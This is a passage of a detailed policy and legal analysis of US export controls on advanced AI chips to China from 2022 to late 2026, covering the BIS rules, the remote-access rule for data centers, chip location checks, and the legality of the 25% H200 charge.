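| November 2026 | Controls on data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | In force since November 19 |

### What BIS set out to stop in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives three main reasons for the controls. The Chinese military was using advanced computers for planning, logistics and autonomous systems, including some for radar and jamming. Weapons designers were using them to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The Chinese government was also using AI to track its citizens without regard for human rights. All three reasons fit the purposes that Congress wrote into ECRA. Officials had specific evidence for some of these claims. For example, China's National University of Defense Technology had used American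 processors to build two supercomputers that the US government believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

The rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The exchange speed matters because developers train large AI models on many linked chips. The processing score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800.

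Most advanced chips come from factories outside the United States, so BIS also wrote new *foreign direct product* rules. Under these rules, US law covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American software or technology, or made it in a plant whose main equipment is based on American technology. A Taiwanese factory that makes an AI chip with such equipment therefore needs a US license to send it to China.

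License officers were to review most applications under a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. BIS expected about 1,600 extra applications a year. It placed similar limits on supplies for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but promised case-by-case review for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

BIS controlled the chip regardless of the buyer, so a Chinese hospital faced the same presumption of denial as a missile institute. Officials justified this by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defense research and makes it hard to tell who will use a product. The law firm Gibson Dunn described the result as an "effective embargo" in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022). Because the controls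 covered civilian AI from the start, a later rule that blocks a civilian company does not by itself show that the goal changed.

### The 2023 revision

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by selling Chinese customers two modified chips, the A800 and H800. Both exchanged data with other chips at speeds below the rule's limit, so they needed no license, but they kept most of the processing power of the originals. Chinese developers could therefore still buy enough computing power to train large models.

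In October 2023, BIS dropped the fast data link from its criteria, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls. It also covered lower-scoring chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine several of them to match one banned chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed two other gaps. It extended the license requirement beyond China to several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, although BIS would generally presume approval for sales there. BIS would also presume denial for a buyer anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This meant a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Dubai.

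These changes were scope growth, because they aimed to stop the same buyers from getting the same computing power. But public commenters on the rule questioned the aim itself. One argued that China's military systems mostly rely on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons.

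Another commenter cited a speech in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough. Sullivan wanted "as large a lead as possible". BIS agreed that its controls were consistent with this policy but tied them to military and human rights concerns. It denied imposing them as "protective trade measures".

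Keeping the largest possible lead is a broader aim than keeping chips out of weapons laboratories. ECRA lists the American military's qualitative lead among its purposes, but its clause on leadership in science and technology is mainly a caution to officials against controls that damage American companies. Even without a new rule, a fixed limit for Chinese buyers widens the gap as American chips improve.

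BIS came closest to naming a condition for ending the controls when it explained its choice of products. It wanted to control "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but could not make at home, and it promised to adjust the controls as Chinese production developed. On that reasoning, a control on a chip would lose much of its purpose once Chinese factories could supply an equivalent.

### A license system for the whole world

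On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the framework exempted 18 allies, barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, and capped exports to about 120 other countries. BIS also planned to control the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In *Advanced Compute Resources*, BIS said it aimed to build "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI".

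Smuggling gave the government a reason to watch third countries, since a chip sold to a reseller in one country can end up in another. The caps went well beyond that problem, covering Switzerland and Poland, which nobody had accused of arming China. The largest American cloud companies could get broad permission to build abroad, but only if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. That condition does little to keep chips from the Chinese military. It was meant to influence where the AI industry would grow, which BIS had not given as a reason in 2022. The framework contains the clearest change of goal of all the measures BIS adopted to tighten the controls.

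Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. The administration argued that the framework would burden American companies and damage relations with countries placed in the lower tier. Although these reasons are commercial and diplomatic, ECRA requires officials to weigh the economic effects of controls, and dropping the caps brought policy closer to its 2022 aim.

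The administration carried out the change carelessly. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, but the old rule's text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

### The notice of May 31, 2026

The missing notice created doubt about the parent-company test. When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it moved some existing license requirements to a different part of the regulations. Once officials stopped enforcing the rule, some companies began to ask whether those requirements still applied. Chinese technology companies with subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan bought advanced chips there, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

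On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. The memo claimed that the administration had in effect removed all limits on Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance saying that sellers still needed a license if a buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS said this requirement had applied continuously since November 2023.

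Some Trump officials privately disagreed, according to Bloomberg reporting that Tech Times relayed. Companies that sold chips during that period may have broken the law if BIS is right. The dispute matters less to the controls' aim, because BIS added no new purpose and only restated a 2023 test that closed an obvious gap. The government may have left that gap open for about a year through poor drafting, and nothing suggests that it did so to help Chinese buyers or win something in return.

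### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

The suspension of the affiliates rule was deliberate. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that need a license to receive American goods because officials consider them a security or foreign policy risk. BIS issued the affiliates rule in September 2025, extending these restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. Before that, a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule affected AI chips less than chipmaking tools and ordinary components, because the parent-company test already covered most advanced chips sold to subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

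China responded in October with broad new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need to make strong magnets for cars, missiles and aircraft. Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce at the end of that month. According to the White House's summary of the deal, the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule and China agreed to suspend its new rare earth controls. The Chinese business outlet Caixin (2025) reported that the American suspension took effect on November 10 and was to last one year.

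When the year ended, BIS extended the rule's suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS explained its legal authority to make the change but gave no security reason for it in the notice's background section. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the truce.

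China extended its own concessions at almost the same time. The table shows how closely the dates match.

| Government | Suspended measure | Extended period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Restrictions on affiliates of listed companies | November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027 |
| China | Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | Two months from November 10, 2026 |
| China | Measures against 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity" list | Two months from November 10, 2026 |
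| China | Near-ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | November 28, 2026 to January 27, 2027 |

The Chinese commerce ministry said the extension for the 16 entities carried out the results of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The two governments held that round in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) covers the later extension for metals. China had also first suspended those controls in November 2025.

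BIS suspended the rule because of trade talks, not because the listed companies had changed. Their subsidiaries were as much of a risk in November 2025 as in September, and if that risk was never serious, BIS had little reason to restrict them in the first place.

Trading the rule for access to rare earths is easier to defend than trading it for soybean sales would have been, because American weapons makers depend on Chinese rare earths and ECRA lists the strength of the defense industrial base among its purposes. Officials may reasonably have judged that losing these metals would harm the military more than some purchases by Chinese subsidiaries would. But such a bargain also gives a government a reason to write controls that it plans to give up later, and the other side a reason to threaten new restrictions of its own.

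Chips themselves had already become part of the negotiations. In April 2025 the government required licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the 2023 limits. In July it agreed to grant them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the decision as part of the negotiations over rare earths. In January 2026 BIS opened the more powerful H200 to case-by-case licensing, with a required payment to the US government.

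### Renting chips in other countries

Controls on shipping chips do not stop a Chinese company from renting them. The 2023 parent-company test covered sales to Chinese companies but did not clearly cover sales to a Malaysian data center that rents its chips to those companies.

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

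The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, which takes about 2,500 chips that score 4,800 each, or far fewer of the newest chips. An operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work across several linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers a data center that already owns its chips, because BIS treats a change in how the chips are used as a new transfer that needs a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

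BIS called the new control a "logical extension" of the limits on selling chips to the same companies, and in terms of computing power it is. A rented chip trains a model as well as one in the customer's own building. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, under an executive order.)

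The threat BIS cites has changed more than its method. In 2022 it described what the Chinese military and police were doing with advanced computers. In 2026 it described what any advanced AI model could help with, from weapons design to cyberattacks and disinformation, and set out to make it harder for companies from embargoed countries to train such models. AI has become far more capable since 2022, so a wider list of dangers is reasonable. But BIS now justifies the control by what a company's model could contribute to, without having to show that the company works with the military, and that reasoning makes almost any leading Chinese AI developer a security risk.

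However, the data-center rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasoned that these pose a smaller threat. The exemption fits a security aim well, since recommendation software has little military use. It also weakens the 2022 argument that officials cannot separate civilian from military use in China. But it may be hard to enforce, because an operator could later use the same chips to train a general model.

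#### Five countries added

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, meaning buyers might pass the chips on to someone else. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS can justify the exemption because American companies are easier to supervise and punish, but it also gives them an advantage over local rivals, who must wait for licenses to buy the same chips. The effect resembles that of the Diffusion Rule on a smaller scale, though BIS chose these countries because of a specific risk.

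BIS warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions as well as tighter export rules. ECRA covers exports, so an import restriction would probably need a different law, such as Section 232. The government would then be using trade penalties to enforce a security control, whereas in the truce it suspended one to get trade concessions.

#### Who wrote the rule

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the 2025 trade talks with China, so his department's role could mean that negotiators now influence chip controls. In this case, however, the rule tightened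 controls, and it came a week after BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule.

Politics may explain the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that the resignation had increased concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. The rental gap existed before the scandal, which may have made officials act faster without changing their aim.

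BIS used its ECRA exemption to issue the rule without first inviting comments, as Johnson noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the rule's statements about older data-center deals, calling some of them "contestable".

The new control is also less strict than the one it extends. BIS will review license applications for these data centers case by case, while in 2022 it presumed denial for most chip sales to China. Case-by-case review lets officials distinguish harmless customers from dangerous ones, but it also lets them approve licenses for reasons unrelated to security. Outsiders would struggle to notice such approvals because BIS keeps most licensing information confidential.

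### Chips that report where they are

Some members of Congress want to use the chips themselves to combat smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. License holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

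One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. The location is approximate, and the check works only if the chip's identity is hard to copy.

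Location checks would fit the 2022 aim better than most alternatives. BIS now requires licenses for whole countries because it cannot tell which chips will leave them. With reliable location reports, it could act only against buyers whose chips move. But the checks would not address remote access, because a rented chip stays where its owner reported it.

Nvidia has opposed tracking features and remote shutdown switches, arguing that they would create weaknesses for hackers and damage trust in American technology. The concern about trust is partly about sales, but it has some basis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Location checks would also be a new kind of control, because export licenses apply before a chip changes hands, while the checks would let the government monitor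 it for years afterward. If Congress limited the location reports to detecting diversion, the controls would grow in scope but keep their goal, which would change if officials used the reports to watch foreign companies' business more generally.

### Containment, evasion or bargaining?

As soon as BIS issued the 2022 rule, China's foreign ministry argued that Washington was abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. Some American observers agree about the effect but do not share the objection. Gregory Allen of CSIS titled his October 2022 analysis *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a geopolitical effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for "military and civilian purposes". The best evidence for this view is that the controls cover civilian buyers, that BIS endorsed Sullivan's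 policy of keeping the largest possible lead, and that the 2026 rule is meant to hinder companies' training of advanced models.

BIS presents its record as a series of responses to evasion, and the order of events supports this fairly well. BIS changed the thresholds after Nvidia designed chips around them, added the parent-company test to cover subsidiaries, and wrote the data-center rule after Chinese companies turned to renting computing power. The main exception is the Diffusion Rule's caps on friendly countries, which the government abandoned.

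But much of what BIS treated as evasion was legal. Nvidia complied with the 2022 thresholds when it sold the H800, and a Chinese startup that rented chips in Malaysia was using an ordinary commercial service. These were gaps in the controls only if the aim was to keep advanced computing power from all Chinese companies, including civilian ones. Whether that aim counts as security depends on how often civilian computing power in China reaches the military. BIS has given examples of Chinese institutions with military ties, but it has not published evidence on how much the armed forces gain from ordinary companies' chips. The four years of changes can therefore be seen as repairs to the original rule or as economic containment, depending on how convincing one finds the concern about military-civil fusion.

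Critics of the H20 decision complained instead that the government was giving up controls it needed. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was among 20 former officials and experts who urged Lutnick in July 2025 to reverse the decision, calling the sales a strategic mistake that would help China's military. The suspension of the affiliates rule supports this view most clearly, because its dates followed the trade talks and BIS gave no security reason. The view goes too far if it implies that the government would trade away every control, because the 2022 and 2023 limits still cover the most advanced chips and the government tightened the rules on data centers while the truce was in force.

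The evidence for a change of goal is therefore strongest where officials loosened controls. When BIS tightened them, it could usually cite a workaround, even if its view of the threat had broadened. The affiliates rule will be an early test of which motive now dominates, because its suspension ends on January 10, 2027. If talks fail and BIS lets the rule take effect, it will restrict the subsidiaries it considered a risk in 2025, but the failed talks will have determined the timing.

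## Why does selling AI chips to China now carry a 25% charge?

Selling AI chips to China carries a 25% charge because President Trump wanted the government to receive a share of the sales, and officials found a way to collect it as an import duty. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, on condition that a US laboratory tests them first. Trump had signed a 25% tariff on the same chips the day before, so the duty applies when they arrive for testing. The Congressional Research Service calls the combination the *Chips Arrangement*.

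### From 15% to 25%

The idea of a charge began with Nvidia's H20 chip. The Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In August Trump announced that Nvidia would get its licenses if it paid the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. He said that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something", a remark the lawyer Vivian Dong uses as evidence in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026).

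Nvidia never paid the 15%. Its general counsel, Timothy Teter, told congressional investigators under oath on December 2, 2026 that the company had refused because "no regulation, no statute" supported the demand. He added that ECRA bars license fees and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, also reports Teter's account that Trump was "casting around" for a rate, asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, and that Huang explained the effect on the business.

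Teter had an interest in showing that Nvidia obeyed the law, but his account is consistent with what Trump said in public. It also suggests that security did not determine the rate. According to Teter, Trump asked how much the seller could bear, whereas an official who wanted a tariff to bring chip production home would ask how high it had to be to make a factory in Arizona worthwhile.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, and that the government would take 25%. He said the "same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and others. He did not say what the 25% would be a share of, though he later described the government as "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value". The White House said the chips would undergo a security review in the United States, and that the government would collect its share as a tariff when they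 arrived from Taiwan.

On December 22, the commerce secretary sent Trump the report that Section 232 requires. By then the administration had announced the charge's rate, the product it would cover and where it would be collected.

### How an import duty taxes an export

Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, which created the tariff, on January 14, 2026, and BIS issued its license rule the next day. Neither document mentions a charge for selling to China. Companies pay one only when they have to comply with both.

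The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The processing limit is more than four times the score at which the 2022 controls began. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. The change applies only to chips shipped from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips that would go straight from a factory in Taiwan to China.

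A company that wants a license must have a sample from each batch tested in the United States by a laboratory that is headquartered there and has no financial interest in the sale. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so the company has to ship them to the United States for testing and then back to Asia.

Customs usually refunds import duty on goods that later leave the country, a long-standing practice called *drawback*. Trump ruled out drawback for the chip tariff, as he had for steel. But most imported steel stays in the United States, whereas nearly every chip that owes this duty leaves.

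*The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* (2026), by Johannes Fritz, who runs a foundation that monitors trade policy, describes how the charge works. Officials relax an export control, require a test that routes the chips through the United States, and tax them when they enter. Fritz was unsure whether officials had planned this or arrived at it without a plan. The White House's explanation in December removes most of that doubt, because it already linked the American review to collecting the money.

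The test has a security purpose. BIS wants to confirm that a chip is no more powerful than its license allows, which is reasonable given Nvidia's history of designing chips around the limits. But an American laboratory could measure a chip's speed just as well at a site in Taiwan. Requiring the test to take place in the United States adds little to the check, and without that requirement there would be no import to tax.

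#### A worked example

Suppose customs values an AI chip at $30,000 when it arrives. The duty depends on where the chip comes from and where it is going.

| Route | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to a US laboratory, then China | $7,500 | The chip enters the country for testing, and customs gives no refund when it leaves |
| Taiwan to a data center in Texas | $0 | Trump exempted chips for US data centers |
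| Arizona factory to a US laboratory, then China | $0 | The chip never enters the country as an import |
| Taiwan straight to a data center in Germany | $0 | The chip never enters the United States, and the testing condition covers only China and Macau |
| Taiwan straight to China | $0 | The chip never enters the United States, but BIS will presumably refuse the license |

The Arizona case was hypothetical in January, when Fritz noted that no American plant could make the H200 or MI325X. If an Arizona factory sent its chips abroad for packaging, the final stage of assembly, it might also owe duty when they came back.

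The $7,500 may be less than a quarter of what the Chinese buyer pays, because the duty applies to the chip's value when it enters the United States and Nvidia could sell it for more. Nvidia can try to add the duty to its price or accept a smaller profit. It said it might not be able to pass on all, or any, of the cost of the earlier 15% demand.

### Does the duty fit its finding?

The commerce secretary found that the United States makes too few chips for its own needs. According to the Federal Register, he reported that radar, electronic warfare and missile guidance depend on high-performance semiconductors, as do all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure. An interruption in foreign supply could strain both the armed forces and industry. This security concern is much stronger than the one behind the duty on kitchen cabinets.

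The duty does almost nothing to reduce American dependence on foreign chip factories. It taxes chips that stop at a US laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, and those chips were never going to be used in American missiles or power grids.

The secretary also made a narrower finding that matches the duty better, that imports of AI chips threaten security when they do not help build up the American technology supply chain. Chips bound for China fit that description, but they enter the country only because BIS requires the test, so the duty responds to imports that the government caused. The Congressional Research Service describes a possible criticism, that officials were "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" when the law lets them impose tariffs to adjust imports.

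Each exemption is defensible. Trump exempted chips for American data centers, which cannot yet buy equivalent chips from American factories, so a duty would raise the cost of AI without adding to supply. He also exempted chips for repairs and let the commerce secretary exempt any other use that strengthens the domestic supply chain. But together the exemptions spare the imports that the country depends on, leaving the tariff on chips that it does not use.

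It is less clear whether the duty would end with the threat. If companies moved production of these chips to the United States, exports to China would stop owing the duty, as in the Arizona example. The commerce secretary must also tell the president if the tariff is no longer necessary. But the revenue depends on the license rule. If BIS stopped requiring tests in the United States, chips could go straight from Taiwan to China and the duty would raise almost nothing, even though the United States would be just as short of factories. And if the United States could meet all its own demand, it would still collect the duty on every Taiwanese chip that passed through on its way to China.

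The Chips Arrangement is therefore a clearer change of goal than presidents' use of steel or car tariffs as bargaining tools. Trump said he wanted money for the licenses, the administration announced the rate before it had a finding, and the tariff applies to few chips other than those that need the licenses.

### The government's best case

Officials defend the license policy and the tariff separately. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that export controls should evolve with technology and that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that the sales give Nvidia money for research and keep Chinese developers building on American products. In ECRA, Congress told officials to consider American companies' ability to compete, so this argument is within the law's purpose.

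BIS also attached conditions that serve American security interests fairly well:

- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.
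- The exporter must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

BIS did not explain why the original danger had receded. In 2022 it presumed that it would deny export licenses for much weaker chips because China could use them for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. In 2026 it still prohibited military uses but otherwise justified its policy by citing American supply and leadership in AI. Trump gave another reason, that the policy would "benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

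The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* argues that the tariff gives companies a reason to produce chips in the United States. Fritz accepts that the incentive exists but calls it secondary. Companies plan chip factories over decades, and few would build one to avoid a tariff that the next president could remove.

The two defenses are more convincing together. Chips that TSMC makes for China take up some of its limited capacity. A government worried about supply could reasonably charge companies for using that capacity on exports, and exempt any company that added capacity at home. On this view, the 25% duty is such a charge, and its exemptions favor the buyers officials want to protect.

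This is a coherent policy, but BIS had already barred companies from exporting chips to China if the sale would delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users. The duty therefore applies only to sales that exporters themselves certify do not reduce American supply.

### Does the duty "adjust imports"?

Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product, but critics say the chip duty doesn't do this, because officials want the chips to enter the country and leave again after importers pay the duty. The Congressional Research Service thinks the broad domestic exemptions may support this argument. Dong relies on the Supreme Court's statement that how a tax works in practice matters more than what it is called.

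The statute's wording favors the government. The Supreme Court accepted fees on imports in *Algonquin*, and a 25% duty at the border adjusts imports more directly than the gasoline fee that a court blocked in 1980. The government can also argue that the tariff could still apply to some chips for domestic use, since importers must qualify for one of the listed exemptions, and that manufacturers could avoid the duty by making the chips in the United States. Courts have also refused to examine whether a commerce secretary's finding of a threat is well founded.

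A challenger would do better to accept the finding and argue that the duty is unrelated to it. The Federal Circuit has let presidents change the rate, timing and list of taxed products, but in those cases the president was still trying to reduce metal imports or keep importers from getting around the duty. Here the president wants the taxed imports to continue. A court could see this difference without second-guessing any military judgment, but it would have to look past the proclamation's stated purpose, which judges have been reluctant to do in tariff cases.

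### Is it a forbidden license fee?

Congress wrote in ECRA that "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering an export license application. Dong argues that the 25% charge is such a fee. Almost nobody pays it except companies using the new license policy, and they are paying for the same thing whether BIS or customs collects the money. The words "in connection with" are broad enough to cover a charge that officials impose under a different law.

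The government can reply that Congress banned only fees for processing license applications. Customs collects the chip duty whether or not an application succeeds, and BIS charges nothing to review one. A company exporting Arizona-made chips would need the same license but owe no duty, which suggests that the duty depends on the import rather than the license. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban, so a court could adopt either reading.

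The history supports Dong's reading. Trump first demanded the money as an explicit condition of the H20 licenses, and the company's lawyer objected that ECRA forbade it. The administration then set a higher percentage for a better chip and collected it at the border. If ECRA's ban covers only charges that BIS collects for its paperwork, it does very little, because the government can always have another office collect the money.

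A challenger would also have to get into court, which is hard because Congress exempted BIS from ordinary judicial review. Dong points to an exception for an agency that plainly violates a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and argues that earlier lawsuits against BIS failed because the plaintiffs could not identify such a prohibition. The fee ban is specific, but the Supreme Court warned in 2025, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, that such claims rarely succeed. The government would also argue that a ban open to two readings is not clear.

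### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has applied it strictly. The Court struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany a shipment, because every export needs one. It has also twice struck down taxes on insurance for export voyages. The clause does allow general taxes that also apply to exporters, such as a corporate income tax.

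The government may also charge exporters for the services they use, but the charge has to match that use. In 1998 the Court struck down a harbor tax on exports partly because it was a percentage of the cargo's value, which is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbor. The chip duty is also a percentage of value, although a laboratory does the same work to test a $30,000 chip as a $10,000 one. Private companies do the testing, not the government, and the administration does not appear to have claimed that the 25% pays for a service.

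Critics mainly argue that the chips enter the United States only to leave again. The government answers that Customs charges the duty on entry, and that the duty doesn't match exports exactly, since some chips imported for domestic use might pay it while American-made chips sent to China would not. The second answer is better than it first looks, because the framers wrote the Export Clause to protect goods exported from the states, and a chip made in Arizona, the plainest example of such a good, pays nothing.

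The administration found a statute under which to collect the money, but in doing so it weakened its position under the Export Clause. Under the 2025 plan, Nvidia would have paid 15% on H20 chips that went from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, and Dong concedes that some cases support limiting the clause to goods shipped from the United States. The H200 does ship from the United States, so its sale fits the text of the clause more closely.

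The Export Clause is probably the critics' best argument. Congress could amend Section 232 or repeal the ECRA fee ban, but it cannot authorize an export tax. Judges also have less reason to defer to the president on the meaning of the Constitution than on a finding about national security. In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts used the clause to show that IEEPA's power to "regulate" exports could not include taxing them.

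### Who could sue?

In the IEEPA case, small importers sued because the tariffs were ruining them and they had nothing to lose. The companies that pay the chip duty want the arrangement to continue. If Nvidia persuaded a court to cancel the 25% charge, the government could stop granting licenses, and Nvidia would lose its sales to China. Fritz adds that companies also fear retaliation through unrelated channels.

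Nvidia publicly welcomed the arrangement, saying it struck "a thoughtful balance". CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes how hard the company had campaigned for access to China. Teter, the lawyer in the title, told investigators that the 15% demand had no legal basis. Nvidia did not pay that earlier demand, but a customs duty is harder to refuse.

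Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that ECRA prohibits payments for licenses. They asked only to see its records, so a victory would not cancel the duty. Shareholders often use such requests to gather evidence for a later case against directors.

Anyone else who wants to challenge the arrangement needs *standing*, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury, trace it to the government's action and show that a court could remedy it. Dong lists many possible plaintiffs, and the table shows their main claims and the difficulty each would face.

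| Possible plaintiff | Claimed injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon | Competition from the H200 | If a court canceled only the duty, the H200 would become cheaper |
| AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Stronger Chinese rivals | They would have to trace lost business to these particular chips |
| Cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle | Chinese customers buy chips instead of renting them | Since November 2026 some of that rental business has needed its own license |
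| American buyers of AI chips | Delays and higher prices | Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders |
| Other chip designers that use TSMC, such as Apple and Qualcomm | Less factory capacity | BIS has a similar condition on capacity, though it protects only chips for American users |
| Chinese buyers such as Alibaba and ByteDance | Higher prices | They would rather pay than risk losing the chips |
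| States that tax Nvidia's profits | Lower tax receipts | Sales to China may raise Nvidia's profits even after the duty |

Among these plaintiffs, competitors and American customers object to the licenses, while Chinese buyers and the states object to the charge. Dong argues that Trump would not have allowed the sales without the payments, so a court that found the payments illegal would have to undo the licenses too. Trump's remarks support this. But BIS justified its rule without mentioning the payments, and a judge could cancel the tariff and leave the rule in place, which would make the competitors worse off than before they sued.

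The states avoid that problem because removing the charge would benefit them even if nothing else changed. Most states tax a company's net income in proportion to the share of its sales made in the state. If Nvidia absorbs the $7,500 duty on a chip and makes 10% of its sales in California, which taxes corporate income at 8.84%, California would lose about $66 ($7,500 × 0.10 × 0.0884). On 100,000 chips it would lose $6.6 million, which is small for a state but large enough to sue over.

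The government would answer that California should compare the taxed sale with no sale at all. If Nvidia earns $10,000 on each chip after paying the duty, the arrangement increases the income that the state can tax. Whether California has lost money depends on whether the judge thinks Trump would have granted the licenses without the charge. Trump's remarks suggest that he would not have, which helps the competitors' case but hurts the states'.

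A lawsuit is still possible despite these obstacles, and a trade association could spread the risk among its members. But each group that could sue has either a weaker claim than Nvidia or a reason to stay out. The Congressional Research Service notes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the president has this power. One House bill, H.R. 6875, would block licenses for certain chips to China unless Congress passed a law approving each one.

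### What Congress has found out

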